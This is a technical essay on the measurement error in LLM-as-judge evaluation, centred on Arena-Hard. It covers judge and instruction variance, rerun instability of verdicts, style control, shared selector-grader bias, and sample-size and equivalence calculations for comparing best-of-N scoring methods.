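Even a band that includes variation between prompts usually assumes one grading judge and one set of instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds these choices to the variance and calls the result total evaluation error. With n prompts, m judges and w versions of the judges' instructions, the main terms for an average score are

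variance = σ²(prompts)/n + σ²(judges)/m + σ²(instructions)/w + σ²(prompts × judges)/(n × m) + σ²(instructions × judges)/(w × m).

The two-factor terms measure interactions, such as one judge being unusually strict on particular prompts. Adding prompts shrinks the first and fourth terms but not the other three.

Suppose changing the judge and its instructions typically moves a win rate by 3 points. With 500 prompts and a 60% win rate, the usual 95% band is ±4.3 points, and a band that includes this variation is ±7.3. With 5,000 prompts, the usual band shrinks to ±1.4 but the wider one only to ±6.0, so the usual band understates the uncertainty more on larger benchmarks.

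In Messing's two applications to real data, on the safety of responses and on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large. In the safety test, three judges rated 141 responses, and terms involving judges accounted for 73% of the variance of the average rating. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one version.

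A simulation with matches from Chatbot Arena tested whether naive 95% intervals, each based on one judge with one set of instructions, contained the average verdict over three judges and five versions of the instructions. With 100 matches, they did so about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average verdict for their own judge and instructions. The test measures agreement with that panel of judges, not with human preferences.

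Some published intervals are narrower still because they include only the variation between reruns on fixed tasks. Messing reanalysed one example, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16. This removes the apparent evidence that those four pairs differ, though it doesn't prove that the models are equally good.

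A band also doesn't show how many versions a developer tried before choosing one to plot. Reporting the best of K equally good versions inflates the result, on average, by the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The winning score in best-of-N is too high for the same reason. With five versions tested on the same prompts and a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, the best one would look 2.0 points better than it is, on average.

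The figures of 53–70% apply to average scores, and the problem may be smaller for the difference between two scoring methods. If a lenient judge raises both methods' win rates by 4 points, the paired difference doesn't change. It could still change if a judge favours the kind of response that one method tends to select, such as longer answers. Messing's model does not include interactions between judges and the systems they grade, so it can't estimate this effect. An evaluator can check for it by having a second judge grade the same selected responses and comparing the two paired differences.

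## How Arena-Hard produces a score and how repeatable it is

Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. A language model judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer, and the result is a single win rate with an error interval. In one experiment, regrading the same answers with the same judge moved the score by about one point but changed the outcome on about a fifth of the prompts.

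### Choosing the prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built the original version from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and prompts in other languages than English, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. A greeting scored zero, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scored seven. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. (The announcement on Arena's site gives the topic cut-off as six.)

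This filter favours prompts that separate strong models from weak ones. In three pairs of models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, the stronger model's lead became clearer as the prompts' quality scores rose. Prompts that separate GPT-4 from Llama-2 may be worse at distinguishing two ways of choosing among one model's responses.

### From two verdicts to a win rate

The judge reads the prompt and two answers, labelled A and B. Its instructions are to write its own answer first, compare both answers with that, correct any mistakes, and consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. It then gives one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. The judge repeats the task with the answers swapped, so that any preference for the answer shown first tends to cancel out. This gives 1,000 verdicts per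 model, at a cost of $25 according to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which announced the benchmark.

A slight preference counts as one win, a strong preference as three, and a tie as half a win for each side. Here are invented verdicts on four prompts.

| Prompt | Baseline's answer first | Candidate's answer first | Candidate's wins | Baseline's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
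| 1 | Candidate significantly better | Candidate slightly better | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | Tie | Baseline slightly better | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Baseline slightly better | Baseline slightly better | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Candidate slightly better | Baseline slightly better | 1 | 1 |

The candidate has 5.5 of the 10 wins, so it scores 55%. If each prompt counted once, it would have one win, one tie and two losses, for a score of 37.5%. Arena-Hard's win rate is therefore not the share of prompts a model wins, and a scoring method could raise it by turning slight wins into strong ones.

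The weighting can also change the order of closely matched models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* spaces the five verdicts evenly from 0 to 1, which puts GPT-4o from May 2024 at 66.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 at 66.6%. On Li and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-4o scores 79.2% and Claude 79.3%. (Neither gap is large enough to show which model is better.)

Arena-Hard next fits a Bradley–Terry model that assigns a strength to each language model rather than a reward to each response. Without further adjustments, this step does not change the scores, because every comparison involves the same baseline. A model with 55% of the wins is assigned the strength that predicts a 55% win rate.

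The interval comes from bootstrapping the comparisons. The 2024 version resamples them 100 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Only two or three of the 100 scores fall beyond each end of that range, so the ends are imprecise.

The published intervals may also be too narrow. Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points, whereas 500 simple wins and losses at that rate would give a margin of about plus or minus 4.3 points. Ties and split verdicts explain part of the difference. But Li and colleagues describe resampling the comparisons, which treats the two verdicts on a prompt, one for each answer order, as independent. If the two verdicts always agreed, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.4.

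The intervals reflect some of the judge's inconsistency, since an erratic judge adds variation to the verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that measures of judge inconsistency were positively correlated with the width of Arena-Hard's intervals. But a preference that the judge applies every time need not widen them.

### Style control

Judges often favour longer or more heavily formatted answers. Style control tries to remove this effect by adding four differences between the answers to the Bradley–Terry model: their length and their density of headers, bold text and lists. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 becomes

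P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β₁ − β₂ + γ · z])),

where β₁ and β₂ are the two models' strengths, z contains the style differences, and γ contains the weights that best fit the verdicts. Arena-Hard then computes the score from the strengths alone, as an estimate of the win rate if both models wrote in the same style. Style differences are proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. A further step puts the features on a common scale.

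Li and colleagues tested the adjustment by changing only the instructions to Llama-3.1-70B.

| Instruction to the model | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Use as much formatting as possible | 44.9% | 34.9% |

Asking for detail raised the ordinary score by nine points and slightly lowered the adjusted one. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the adjusted score through length or formatting. The last row suggests the adjustment can overcorrect, because heavy formatting barely changed the ordinary score but lowered the adjusted score by almost seven points.

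If a reward model scores long responses higher, its best-of-N selections might beat another scorer's without style control but lose with it. The regression also can't separate the judge's bias toward length from the value of useful extra text, so the adjusted score may leave out some real quality.

### The 2024 version and v2.0

An Arena-Hard score is hard to interpret without knowing the version and settings. LMArena's official data collection, *Arena-Hard-Auto*, lists updates in April and May 2025, around the release of v2.0.

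| | 2024 version | v2.0, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500, from 250 topics | 500, of which 253 are coding and 247 mathematics |
| Baseline | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini |
| Judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 2.5 officially, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative |
| Style control | Optional | Part of the official configuration |

The v2.0 settings come from Yorke, who checked the documentation for the code version used in the October 2026 study. The default judge in that code was GPT-4.1, but the documentation listed Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official configuration. Two people who report "Arena-Hard v2.0" scores may therefore have used different judges. Scores from v2.0 and the earlier version are not comparable, because 60% against GPT-4-0314 is a much weaker result than 60% against o3-mini.

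### What separability measures

Li and colleagues call two models separated if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and define separability as the share of model pairs that a benchmark separates. Of the 190 pairs among the 20 models they tested, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% (166 pairs) and MT-Bench separated 22.6%. Because both benchmarks were run on the same models, this is good evidence that Arena-Hard distinguishes between models better than MT-Bench does.

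High separability is weak evidence that a benchmark can distinguish closely matched systems. The 20 models differed widely, with Vicuna-33B scoring 8.6% and Claude 3 Opus 60.4%. If 20 models were evenly spaced between those two scores, neighbours would be 2.7 points apart. With intervals of plus or minus 2.5 points, the 19 neighbouring pairs would overlap and the other 171 pairs would not. Separability would be 90%, even though the benchmark could not separate any model from its neighbours. On the 2024 leaderboard, the five highest scores ranged from 77.6% to 79.3%, and all five intervals overlapped.

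Two scoring methods applied to one model's candidates are likely to have win rates as close as those of neighbouring models on a leaderboard. If their true win rates differ by 2 points and each has an accurate confidence interval of plus or minus 2.5 points, the intervals will overlap about 95% of the time, even if the errors are independent. A paired comparison would be more sensitive.

High separability also doesn't show that the ranking is right. A judge that always chose the longer answer would clearly separate models that write at different lengths. In Li and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge lowered separability only from 87.4% to 83.7%, but agreement with Chatbot Arena's human rankings fell from 90.9% to 66.7%. Their agreement measure gives a pair 1 if both rankings separate it in the same order, −1 if they separate it in opposite orders, and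 0 if either fails to separate it. (Chatbot Arena separated only 85.8% of the pairs, so an average over all pairs could not reach 90.9%. The published figures probably leave some pairs out.)

### Regrading the same answers

Yorke measured how much the judge alone contributes to the variation in v2.0 scores. GPT-4.1 mini was the candidate and o3-mini the baseline, and their answers to the 500 prompts never changed. GPT-4.1 judged them at temperature 0 under eight sets of instructions, which combined three choices:

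- Arena-Hard's usual criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first;
- reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict label alone;
- no description of the task, or a sentence calling it a coding task.

Yorke ran the default instructions three times and each of the other seven sets twice, for 17 runs in total, all on one day. The main score spaces the five verdicts evenly from 0 to 100. For each prompt, the average score across the two orders decides whether the outcome is a win, a tie or a loss. Arena-Hard's weighted wins lead to the same conclusions as the main score.

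| Instructions | Average score | Change from default | Outcomes that differ from default | Outcomes that differ between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.45 | – | – | 21.2% |
| Coding description | 53.87 | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | 52.96 | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.09 | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| Label only | 49.36 | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
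| Label only, coding description | 49.92 | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.48 | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% |
| All three changes | 49.74 | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% |

The three default runs scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. Although these scores differ by at most 1.2 points, an average of 21.2% of outcomes changed between two runs. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results kept the same outcome in all 17 runs.

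Some of the differences between two sets of instructions would have occurred on a rerun anyway, so Yorke estimates the effect of the instructions by subtracting the average of the two rerun rates. For label-only judging, this gives 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2, or 28.2 percentage points. The same calculation gives 6.7 points for putting accuracy first and 3.8 for the coding description. The coding description had a clear effect only on the mathematics prompts, for which it was false.

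The label-only version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes, so Yorke attributes the 4.09-point fall to all the changes together. The 95% interval for the fall is 2.47 to 5.68 points, which leaves little doubt that the combined changes matter for this pair of models.

A small change in score can move a model several places in rank. Yorke scored the three default runs by Arena-Hard's own method and compared them with Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28, because several neighbouring models were within about two points of one another. Yorke kept the verdicts on the other models fixed, so regrading every model could move the ranks further.

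### Why most of the changes cancel

Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so most of the changes offset one another. Most changes were also small shifts into or out of a tie. On average, a rerun reversed the winner on only 2.0% of prompts.

A simple calculation gives the right order of magnitude. If a share f of n prompts changes by half a win, each in a random direction, the win rate typically moves by

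50 × √(f / n) points.

With f at 21% and n at 500, this is 1.0 point.

Under label-only judging, 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% changed winner. Because most of the changes were towards ties, they don't cancel out. More ties pull any score towards 50%, so the effect on another model could be quite different. A model that usually beats the baseline might lose more than four points, and one that usually loses might gain.

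The unstable prompts were mostly close calls. Yorke grouped the prompts by how strongly a separate default run had favoured either model. A rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been ties in that run, but only about 5% of those with the two strongest levels of preference. The rule for combining verdicts adds a little instability because it counts a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. Treating such prompts as ties lowers the share of outcomes that change on a rerun from 21.2% to 19.3%.

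Yorke chose this pair because its published result was close to 50%, which makes close calls more common. Two models of very different strength would probably produce more stable outcomes. The rerun rates also apply only to GPT-4.1 as the judge, without style control. Yorke never reran the official judge, Gemini 2.5.

Two judges can produce similar average scores while disagreeing on many prompts. In a single run, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed the score by 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-4.1 lowered the score by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of outcomes. These runs also differed in settings such as reasoning and output limits, so the judge models may not account for all the differences.

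None of this shows which verdicts are correct, since most prompts have no answer that a program can check. One exception was a programming problem with three worked examples. The candidate's program failed all three examples and the baseline's passed them, yet the default judge recorded a decisive win for the candidate in May. It reversed that verdict when Yorke repeated the run in August.

A developer comparing two scoring methods on all 500 prompts can tolerate a change of about one point between reruns if they expect the methods to differ by several points. The individual verdicts are much less reliable as preference labels for training or as a list of prompts on which a new method failed.

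### Does the judge follow its criteria?

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) notes that benchmarks such as Arena-Hard must specify judging criteria as well as a metric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges apply such criteria. They used Arena-Hard's 2024 prompts, but with their own instructions and four other judges. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers then used a regression to try to predict the overall verdict from the five separate verdicts, along with the squares and products of those five.

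| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Unexplained variance is not necessarily noise, despite the paper's title. It would also arise if a judge's verdicts consistently depended on something outside the five criteria. Judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion matters in the prompt's domain, so the right weights could differ between a coding prompt and a writing prompt, and a regression with one set of weights would leave that variation unexplained. Rerunning the judges, as Yorke did, would show how much of the unexplained variance is random.

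The results still give reason not to rely on a judge's separate scores for each criterion. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so a style score added little information to a correctness score. Judges may form one overall impression, or good answers may tend to be good in every respect.

Feuer and colleagues also argue that the Bradley–Terry step hides uncertainty. They report that the five criteria explain 99.8% of the variance in the rankings after aggregation, but averaging over 500 prompts would remove most prompt-level variation even without a Bradley–Terry model. They say the method imposes a consistent order on preferences that may not have one, as when model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Arena-Hard's data contain no such cycles, because it compares every model only with the baseline, o3-mini. As a result, two models' scores do not directly show which of the two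 a judge would prefer.

### When the selector and the grader share preferences

If a developer uses GPT-4.1 both to select responses and to grade them on Arena-Hard, the benchmark counts the errors that the two steps share as quality. The running example, in which quality and the selector's errors each have a variance of 100, shows how large this effect can be. It compares two grading judges whose errors each have a variance of 50, one with errors independent of the selector's and one that shares all of its errors with the selector. The second judge's errors make up half of the selector's error variance. The win rates are against a fresh response from the same model.

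| Grading judge | Measured gain over a random response | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 12.5 points | 83.5% |
| Independent errors | 12.5 points | 78% |
| Shared errors | 18.7 points | 90% |

The selected responses are equally good in all three rows. Independent errors push the win rate towards 50%, while shared errors inflate it. Under the normal model, the inflation of the average gain has a simple formula:

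measured gain = true gain × (1 + shared error variance / quality variance).

Shared errors can also reverse a comparison between two selectors. Suppose a worse selector has an error variance of 150, with 50 of it shared with the grading judge. Its true gain is 11.2 points, but its measured gain is 16.8. The original selector, if it shares no errors with the judge, has a true and measured gain of 12.5. The worse selector would appear to win by more than four points. Testing more prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain.

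Evidence from search systems suggests that selecting with a judge can still produce real improvements. University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* reports that reranking with a language-model judge improved results when people did the grading. It also warns that as more developers build the judge's preferences into their systems, a judge that once agreed with people may start to give higher scores to systems that resemble it. The page gives no figures for the size of this effect.

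Using a different grading judge should reduce the overlap. On Yorke's measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, reruns of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.763, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini scored 0.435. Two judges that disagree this often can't share all their errors, though they may still share important ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* treats score changes after a switch of judges as a problem of measurement validity. If a method's lead in a best-of-N experiment shrinks sharply under a second judge, shared preferences are a likely cause.

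Li and colleagues found signs that the 2024 benchmark favors models from the judge's own family. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, five OpenAI models ranked an average of 0.6 places higher than in human rankings, and four Claude models ranked an average of one place lower. (The paper reports 0.8 for Claude, apparently because it divides by five instead of four.) Combining the judgments of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed these averages to 0.4 places lower for OpenAI and 0.5 places higher for Claude. With only nine models, these shifts are too small to establish how much bias the second judge removed.

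The University of New Hampshire page argues that combining judges can't be a permanent solution, because developers can train their systems on the same combination. It recommends checking the judge against new human assessments of current systems in every evaluation cycle. To compare two scoring methods, people would need to assess only the prompts where the methods selected different responses.

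## How small a difference a benchmark can detect

With 500 prompts, an evaluator can reliably detect a true difference of about 4 to 6 percentage points between two scoring methods by pairing their results. Without pairing, the difference must be about 9 points. In the running example, the predicted gain from repeated scoring is close to the detection limit if half of the scorer's error is per-call noise, and far below it if a tenth is.

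### The minimum detectable difference

In a paired comparison on n prompts, if the per-prompt differences have standard deviation σ, their average has standard error σ/√n. The smallest difference the evaluator can expect to detect can be derived from this in three steps.

1. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a result significant if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. The measured average varies around the true difference. Eight times in ten, it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below it.
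3. A true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors therefore gives a significant result 80% of the time.

This gives two formulas, one for the minimum detectable difference and one for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × σ / √n

n = (2.80 × σ / δ)².

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that raising the chance of detection from 80% to 90% makes the detectable difference 1.16 times as large.

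| Standard deviation σ | Detectable with 500 prompts | Prompts to detect 2 points | Prompts to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (unpaired, win rates near 50%) | 8.9 points | 9,800 | 39,200 |
| 0.50 | 6.3 points | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 0.40 | 5.0 points | 3,100 | 12,600 |
| 0.32 | 4.0 points | 2,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.30 | 3.8 points | 1,800 | 7,100 |

In the unpaired row, each method's win-or-loss score has a variance of 0.25, and the two variances add up to 0.5. The other rows are for paired comparisons.

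A measured difference can be significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable difference. In the earlier plot example, σ was 0.43, so the minimum detectable difference was 5.4 points, but a measured difference of 5 points was significant because the significance threshold was 3.8 points. The minimum detectable difference is larger because it is used for planning and allows for the chance that the measured difference comes out smaller than the true one.

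The approximation works well with 500 prompts. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) ran simulations of this size, aiming for an 80% chance of detection. The median detection rate was 79% with the standard paired test and 76% with an exact version. On 40 comparisons between real models, an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as a paired one.

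Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in calculating the sample size. Several common calculators assume unpaired data, and a user might multiply their result by one minus the correlation between the two models' scores to allow for pairing. For models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 prompts, half the 1,028 the comparison needs. Calculating the sample size from σ avoids the mistake.

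### When both methods choose the same response

When two scoring methods pick the same response from a shared pool and the evaluator reuses its verdict, their benchmark results on that prompt are identical.

Suppose the methods choose different responses on 40% of prompts. On those prompts, both responses often beat the baseline or both lose to it. If one wins and the other loses on a quarter of that 40%, the methods have different outcomes on 10% of all prompts. When the average difference is small, σ is close to the square root of that share, √0.10 or 0.32, and the detectable difference with 500 prompts is 4.0 points. At that difference, the methods have different outcomes on 50 prompts, and the better method wins 35 of them and the worse one 15.

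If half of the verdicts changed instead of a quarter, σ would be 0.45 and the detectable difference would be 5.6 points. If all of them changed, σ would reach its upper limit of 0.63. An evaluator can calculate this limit before doing any grading.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) gives a real example from a similar problem, choosing which eight frames of a video to show a model. Replacing evenly spaced frames with ones chosen by a selection method changed the outcome on 37 of 200 questions, so σ was 0.43 and the detectable difference was 8.5 points. Published gains from better frame selection are typically 1 to 5 points.

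The smallest detectable difference in the 40% example would rise from 4.0 to about 4.7 points if an evaluator graded identical choices separately and the judge's verdicts changed as often as GPT-4.1's did in Yorke's reruns.

### Can 500 prompts show a gain from repeated scoring?

In the running example, using eight judgments per response instead of one raised the win rate by 3.7 points when half the error was per-call noise. With σ at 0.32, detecting that gain takes about 570 prompts. Detecting a 4-point gain would take about 490.

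When only a tenth of the error was per-call noise, the gain was 0.66 points before rounding, and detecting it would take about 18,000 prompts. That estimate assumes the choices differ on 40% of prompts, which is probably too high because extra judgments change fewer choices when they remove little noise. If the choices differed on 20% of prompts, about 9,000 prompts would be enough. Every version of Arena-Hard has far fewer than that.

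These gains are measured against a fresh response from the same model, so gains against Arena-Hard's fixed baseline can differ. In the first case, eight judgments raise average quality by 0.16 s. If the baseline's responses vary in quality as much as the model's, this raises a 50% win rate by about 5 points, but a 95% win rate by less than 2. Arena-Hard also gives strong preferences extra weight, so its official score could change by a different amount.

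### What a null result excludes

Suppose the 500-prompt experiment finds a difference of 0.5 points that is not significant. With σ at 0.32, the 95% interval runs from −2.3 to 3.3 points. This is evidence against a gain of 3.7 points in that benchmark's win rate, but is compatible with a gain of 0.7 points, no gain, or a small loss.

The interval is more informative than the fact that the result was "not significant". The experiment would produce a non-significant result 95% of the time if there were no gain, 92% of the time if the gain were 0.7 points, and 26% of the time if it were 3.7 points. A non-significant result is therefore moderate evidence against a 3.7-point gain and hardly any evidence against a 0.7-point gain.

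A significant result would also be misleading if the true gain were 0.7 points. The measured difference would have to be at least 2.8 points, four times the true gain, to reach significance, and roughly a tenth of the significant results would show a loss instead of a gain.

Lin shows how unreliable small samples can be. The frame-selection method was 1.2 points more accurate than evenly spaced frames on all 900 questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was less accurate in 35.8% of 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions. Another comparison changed from −3.0 points on the first 200 questions to +0.6 on all 900, so the smaller test would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

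After a null result, evaluators can calculate the test's power to detect the smallest gain that would justify eight times as many scoring calls. This is more useful than calculating power at the observed difference, as some evaluators do, because that figure follows directly from the p-value and adds no information.

### More prompts, more pools or more judging

The variance of the per-prompt difference has several sources, and each remedy reduces only some of them. Miller gives a planning formula that separates variation between prompts from variation between runs. For two scoring methods that share a candidate pool, it becomes

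σ² = prompt variance + (pool variance + judge variance) / K,

where K is the number of fresh candidate pools per prompt, each with its own selections and verdicts.

For the 40% example, suppose the total of 0.10 is made up of 0.02 from prompts, 0.05 from pools and 0.03 from the judge. The judge's figure is roughly what Yorke's reruns imply, and the other two are invented.

| Design | Pools to generate and score | Detectable difference |
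|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one pool each | 500 | 4.0 points |
| The same, with the judge's rerun noise removed | 500 | 3.3 points |
| 500 prompts, four pools each | 2,000 | 2.5 points |
| 500 prompts, unlimited pools | unlimited | 1.8 points |
| 2,000 prompts, one pool each | 2,000 | 2.0 points |

For the same total number of pools, adding new prompts is better than drawing more pools for existing prompts, because new prompts reduce every part of the variance. Extra pools are still useful when suitable prompts are scarce. In Miller's example with 198 questions, answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5.

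Recent measurements suggest that rerunning the judge is usually a less effective use of the budget than collecting more responses. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) collected three responses to each question from three AI products and graded every response three times. The standard deviation between responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times that between gradings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that judge noise was 8% of the variance of paired scores for one model and 12% for another. In Kaplan's study of disposition drift, the scorer's share was 2–16%.

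These judges had an easier task than Arena-Hard's. Shaik and colleagues used a panel of three judges and asked only whether a response made a particular claim. Judge noise may be a larger share of the variance when one judge compares two long answers, which an evaluator can check by regrading a sample of responses.

Using judges from different developers can reduce errors that remain after reruns, but by less than the number of judges suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, even a panel of unlimited size would be equivalent to less than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a different panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and shows that treating every vote as a separate observation can change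 a test's conclusion.

Making more judge calls cannot correct a judge that measures the wrong thing. For a paired comparison, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) bases the effective sample size on how well the judge and people agree about the difference between two responses, rather than about each response's score. Like within-prompt correlation, this measure excludes agreement about which prompts got good answers.

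Detecting a given difference takes more prompts when the prompts are related or when the evaluator runs several tests. Arena-Hard's 2024 version has two prompts from each topic, and if the differences on those two prompts have a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator needs 20% more prompts. Larger groups of related prompts can increase the number far more. Kotawala found that detecting a 6.6-point gap between one pair of models would take 432 questions if all questions were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for similarities within subjects. Testing six values of N with a standard correction for multiple tests takes about 54% more prompts than testing one.

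### Comparing the two choices directly

Judging two selected responses against a fixed baseline misses many differences between them. If both beat the baseline, they get the same verdict even if one is much better. An evaluator can avoid this by asking the judge to compare the two responses directly, which is necessary only on prompts where they differ.

If two methods make different choices on 40% of 500 prompts, the judge compares 200 pairs. A test can then detect a 60% preference for one method's choices, rather than the 50% expected if the methods are equally good. In the running example, where half the error comes from per-call noise, an error-free judge would prefer the choice based on eight judgments in about 65% of these pairs. Detecting that takes about 220 prompts in total, instead of the roughly 570 needed with a baseline. For comparison, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) calculates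 that about 114 observations are enough to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power. A real judge's errors would increase the number of prompts needed, and detecting the smaller predicted gain would still take several thousand.

Direct comparison doesn't produce an Arena-Hard score or show how much better the preferred response is. It is also just as vulnerable to shared errors if the same judge selects and compares the responses.

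Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge, and an evaluator can often find thousands of them. But the model's answers still vary. In Kaplan's study of inference optimizations, an unmodified model attempted 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice, and it was right both times or wrong both times on only 31. The checker can also introduce errors. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the model's measured accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Even with a sound checker, a gain on mathematics problems may not carry over to open-ended prompts, where quality is harder to score.

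### Showing that a difference is small

An evaluator who wants to conclude that repeated scoring isn't worth the extra compute needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the evaluator chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true difference is smaller than the margin in each direction. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

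If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of success with a margin of ±m takes

n = (2.93 × σ / m)² prompts.

The multiplier is 1.645 + 1.28. With σ at 0.32, a margin of ±3 points requires about 950 prompts, and ±2 points requires about 2,100. With 500 prompts, the narrowest practical margin is about ±4 points. If the true difference is not zero, the test needs more prompts.

Singh's published sample sizes use 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success. Both must succeed, so when two models are truly equal, a study of that size would show that they are equivalent only about 60% of the time. For a typical compressed model on the MMLU knowledge test, Singh gives 2,164 questions for a margin of ±2 points, but the corrected figure is about 3,000.

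Choosing the margin after seeing the results weakens a claim of equivalence. Lin's 90% interval for the 1.2-point difference ran from −1.2 to 3.7 points, which fits within ±5 but not ±3, so a researcher who had seen it could call the methods equivalent by choosing ±5. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore describes margins calculated from the data as limits on how large an effect could be, and doesn't claim equivalence. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

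A better test could follow Kaplan's study of inference optimizations. Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale before the run. He also compared two sets of responses from the same unmodified model, where the true difference was zero, so a clear measured difference would have revealed a fault in the experiment. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. A second check of this kind, which used an exact but more complicated method of generating text, exposed two programming errors during development.

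### A study with 1,000 prompts

The following design tests whether averaging eight sampled judgments selects better responses than one greedy judgment. The evaluator fixes N at 16 and the margin at ±3 points before starting.

1. Take 1,000 prompts and sample 16 responses to each from one model. Arena-Hard's two versions could supply 500 prompts each, after removing any duplicates. Their different baselines don't matter, because this design compares the two choices directly.
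2. Score every response with one greedy judgment and eight sampled ones. Break ties with the same random order for both methods.
3. Where the methods choose different responses, have two judges compare them in both orders. Both judges should come from different developers than the scorer. Average the four verdicts into one score per prompt, from 0 to 1. Where the choices are the same, the score is 0.5.
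4. As a null test, use the first and second sampled judgments to make two separate selections. Neither is better on average, so a comparison between them should give about 50%.
5. Ask people to compare a random 100 of the pairs from step 3, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and check how well the judges' preferences match theirs.

If the choices differ on 40% of prompts, σ can't exceed 0.32. The study can then detect an overall score of 52.8%, and if the methods are equally good, it has at least an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within ±3 points. The predicted score in the running example is about 56% if half the error is per-call noise and about 51% if a tenth is, although judge errors would bring both closer to 50%. (Greedy scoring may also differ somewhat from the single noisy judgment in that example.)

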